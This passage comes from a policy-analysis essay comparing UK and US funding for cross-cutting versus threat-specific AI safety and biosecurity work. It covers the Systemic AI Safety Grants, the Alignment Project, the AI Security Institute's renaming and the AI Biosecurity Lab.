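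The programme has lasted more than twenty years, much longer than most of the government's interest in masks. But its annual funding fell from over $900 million in the early 2000s to $735 million by 2023, a loss of about half after inflation. An organised constituency seems to have been strong enough to preserve the grants but not their real value.

In 2025 the White House proposed a 2026 budget that would end federal support for this work, arguing that states could do it better. Some states could probably pay for their own planners, but an outbreak that one state misses will spread to its neighbours, so each has a reason to spend too little. In July 2026 ASPR still described the grants as "critical funding" that helps health departments get stockpiled medicines to people who need them. Its $66.9 billion estimate left out the cost of preparing the whole country to receive and use those medicines,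 though ASPR said future editions might include it.

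## The UK AI Security Institute and Britain's biosecurity laboratory

Britain is a useful comparison because its government has recently funded both cross-cutting and threat-specific work on AI. Since 2024 it has announced grants to protect the systems society depends on, a fund for research on misalignment, and a laboratory for biological threats. The grants and the laboratory are both cross-cutting, but the grants had the smallest budget of the three and the laboratory has the largest.

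| Programme | Announced | Budget | What the budget consists of | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | Up to £8.5 million | Government research grants | 20, for about £4 million |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £27 million | Money pooled from government, companies and philanthropists | 60 in the first round |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | October 2026 | £100 million, plus up to £200 million from companies | Public money for a new institution, plus AI credits, access to models and technical help | None announced at launch |

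These sums aren't directly comparable, because some of the Alignment Project's funding comes from American companies and some of it is computing credits, which the laboratory couldn't use to pay virologists. The government also didn't say how many years the laboratory's £100 million would cover, so it may have to last a long time. But even over ten years, it would provide more each year than the total promised for the systemic grants.

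### Grants for the systems around AI

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the systemic grants at an international summit in Seoul. They were meant to improve society's resilience to the risks of AI, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the programme. Until then, it had concentrated on how people could misuse models and how models could cause harm by accident. Its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* explains that the institute became interested in systemic safety because the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate.

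Suppose a power company uses AI to balance supply and demand. Research on how to keep the grid running when the AI fails is useful whether the cause is a hacker, a misaligned model or an ordinary bug. Such research is cross-cutting, but somebody still has to pay for the changes it recommends.

Applications opened later in 2024, after an election brought in a new government. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* set out a first phase worth £4 million, with around 20 projects receiving up to £200,000 each. The other £4.5 million was to follow in later phases. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* described the first awards as 12-month seed grants, with "more substantial awards" planned for later rounds.

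The 20 projects the Institute chose cover subjects including AI-generated misinformation, critical infrastructure protection and how people interact with AI models, according to Cummings (2026), writing on a company blog about grants.

What happened to the later phases is much less clear. In about March 2025 the grants page of the renamed AI Security Institute listed the programme as closed to applications and didn't mention another round. BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* claims that the government confirmed a second phase of £4–4.5 million that July, with a call for proposals expected in October. But in March 2026 Cummings still described larger rounds as planned. About half of the original budget may therefore have gone unspent for almost two years after the announcement.

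The delay could be sensible, since a funder that gives seed grants presumably wants to see results before making larger awards, and the projects needed a year. The programme may also have lacked a permanent champion. Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'* reported that Shahar Avin would lead it on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group. A secondment is temporary, and somebody has to request the next phase after the secondee leaves. Avin's appointment does count against the idea that people who study extinction ignore everything else, because the programme also covered deepfakes and cyberattacks.

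### A larger fund for one threat

The Alignment Project, which is clearly threat-specific, started with £15 million in July 2025 and grew to over £27 million. Manifund lists Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the project's backers. It doesn't say how much each gave, so the total is a poor measure of how much the British government values alignment.

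*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported in March that over 800 applicants had competed for the first 60 grants. The winning teams work in eight countries and on subjects including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. If the whole £27 million went to them, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice the largest systemic grant. The average may have been lower, since some of the money could have been kept for a second round due to open that summer.

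Outside donors explain at least part of the difference between the two programmes. An AI company that contributes to alignment research can use the results in its own products. The systemic grants had two partners, both public funders: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Hospitals, banks and power companies would each get only a small part of the benefit from research on systemic risks, and each could wait for the others to pay. This is the free-rider problem from the three-funder example, and it fits the claim about cross-cutting work fairly well.

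There are other possible explanations that don't require anyone to have overlooked a benefit. Alignment was already an established research field with hundreds of teams ready to apply, while the Institute described systemic safety as an area it wanted to "kickstart". A small first phase is a reasonable way to find out whether a new field has enough good researchers. The Institute may also have thought misalignment was the more serious problem.

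### From Safety to Security

In February 2025, between the start of the systemic grants and the launch of the Alignment Project, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented this as a renewed focus and said the Institute's work wouldn't change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias.

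Kyle was largely right about the Institute's main work. Dstl's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, from January 2024, advertised posts leading teams on cyber misuse, loss of control and the strength of models' safeguards, but none on bias. The government had also begun to describe AI as a security issue before the name changed. In November 2024 it announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million, almost the same as the whole systemic budget. The Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead* lists the Institute among the laboratory's partners.

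Misalignment stayed within the Institute's remit after the renaming, since the Alignment Project began five months later. The change therefore moved the Institute away from AI ethics without making it choose between misuse and misalignment.

This made funding harder to get for some cross-cutting work. If an outside audit covers racial bias as well as weapons and deception, the Institute now has less reason to count the bias part. Likewise, if a single funder in the three-funder example stopped counting one of the threats, it would no longer prefer the shared network to a specific project. A plan to keep the power grid running would lose much less, because its benefits are mostly about security.

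The Institute's next grant programme supports this distinction. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, a few weeks after the renaming, and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The fund still covered the subject of the systemic grants, and the Institute explained that failures or misuse of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids could cause systemic disruption. But systemic research no longer had its own budget and had to compete with work on cyberattacks and on attempts to bypass models' safeguards.

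The application process could also favour specialists. Shortlisted applicants work with a "Research Sponsor" from the Institute to complete their proposals. A good sponsor can become a project's champion, but applicants whose work doesn't clearly belong to one team may find it harder to find a sponsor. The Institute also normally pays when a project ends, which is easier for a university to manage than for a small non-profit.

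The Institute has been well funded under its new name. Brookes Bell's *UK Government Confirms £55bn Funding Boost for Science and Technology Research* reports an allocation of £240 million, and the government added £120 million in October 2026. The Institute's focus on security may have helped it get this money, some of which could go to cross-cutting research. A remit that excludes some benefits can still produce more cross-cutting work if it attracts a large enough budget.

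### A laboratory for biological threats

The government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026. It will be an independent non-profit that uses advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), its research will cover "a wide range of biological risks, including those enabled by advances in AI". Its remit therefore also includes outbreaks unrelated to AI.

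OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will collaborate on research and offer some of their tools. The headline figure of £300 million combines the companies' promises with £100 million in government cash, so the cash is a better guide to what the laboratory can spend on staff and equipment.

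The laboratory covers a broad range of causes but uses a narrow range of methods. A team that sequences sewage could seek its help in using AI to pick out unfamiliar genetic material, but an engineer with a cheaper air filter has less to offer it. Another £65 million in the same initiative pays for surveillance and for countermeasures against "priority pathogens", which resembles the American practice of buying products for listed threats.

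The laboratory also joins a much larger programme. In June 2025, more than a year before the laboratory's own funding, the government announced £1 billion for biosecurity facilities, ten times the laboratory's public funding. Defra's *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025) presented the money as protection against future pandemics, and the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* gives the facilities' purpose as resilience to "deliberate, accidental or naturally occurring biological incidents". The government thus funded cross-cutting biological defence without giving AI as the reason.

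### Whether one hazard and one owner made the difference

Judging by these three programmes, supporters of cross-cutting work might do better to present a measure as protection against pandemics than as resilience to AI in general. The systemic grants covered many hazards in many industries, and no department was responsible for them all. The laboratory covers one hazard that already had people in charge of it. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024) lists a lead minister, a senior responsible owner and a dedicated Cabinet Office team for the government's biological security strategy.

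But responsibility for biosecurity is spread across several departments. The laboratory's public partners include the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the military's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which answer to different departments. Defra, the environment department, announced the £1 billion, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke for the new laboratory. The Cabinet Office team coordinates these bodies, much as the American biodefence committee was supposed to. The lead minister may have argued for the laboratory inside government, but the public announcements don't attribute the decision to this arrangement.

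The official reasons were mostly about security and growth. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that AI will bring economic benefits only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats. It adds that this protection will give investors the confidence to build in Britain. Narayan also stressed that the country shouldn't rely entirely on foreign technology. An official seeking Treasury money has good reason to mention growth, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that decided the matter. Still, they suggest that the laboratory had several attractions besides addressing a recognised hazard.

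Biosecurity may also have received the money because ministers consider biological risks large. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) notes that these risks regularly rank at the top of the National Risk Register, the official list of emergencies the country might face. COVID-19 had given voters a vivid example. A government that compared all the options by expected harm could have chosen the laboratory over another round of systemic research, regardless of how anyone presented them.

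Recent events are another possible explanation. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to security breaches involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had shut down websites because AI had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. These events probably made spending on AI risks easier to justify, but they explain the biological part less well because they all concerned computer security. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists the £165 million biosecurity initiative as the largest item in the package, ahead of £130 million for cyber defence.

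The rest of the package also shows that a programme can get money without concentrating on one hazard. The AI Security Institute studies several threats and received more new public money than the laboratory. Both are institutions with a name, a staff and a defined job. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a deliberate strategy of creating bodies outside existing departments to handle different aspects of AI. The cyber money follows a similar pattern, with £70 million for a new centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's infrastructure and economy.

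An institution is better placed to keep its funding in later budgets, because its director can ask for more money and its staff will notice a cut. The systemic grants supported 20 separate teams for a year each, and those researchers had little reason to campaign together for the next phase. If this explains the difference, advocates of incident reporting should ask for a permanent office to run a register rather than a series of research grants. The office could cover many hazards, as long as everyone knew it was responsible for the register.

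The laboratory also has powerful allies in the AI companies. Matt Clifford, who used to advise the prime minister on AI and now leads international affairs at Anthropic, publicly praised the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic can point to the laboratory as evidence that their models protect people, and its researchers may become paying customers when the credits run out. This gives the companies a reason to defend its budget, which American mask makers didn't have to the same degree. It also gives them a reason to prefer biosecurity projects that need their models over those that don't, such as better ventilation.
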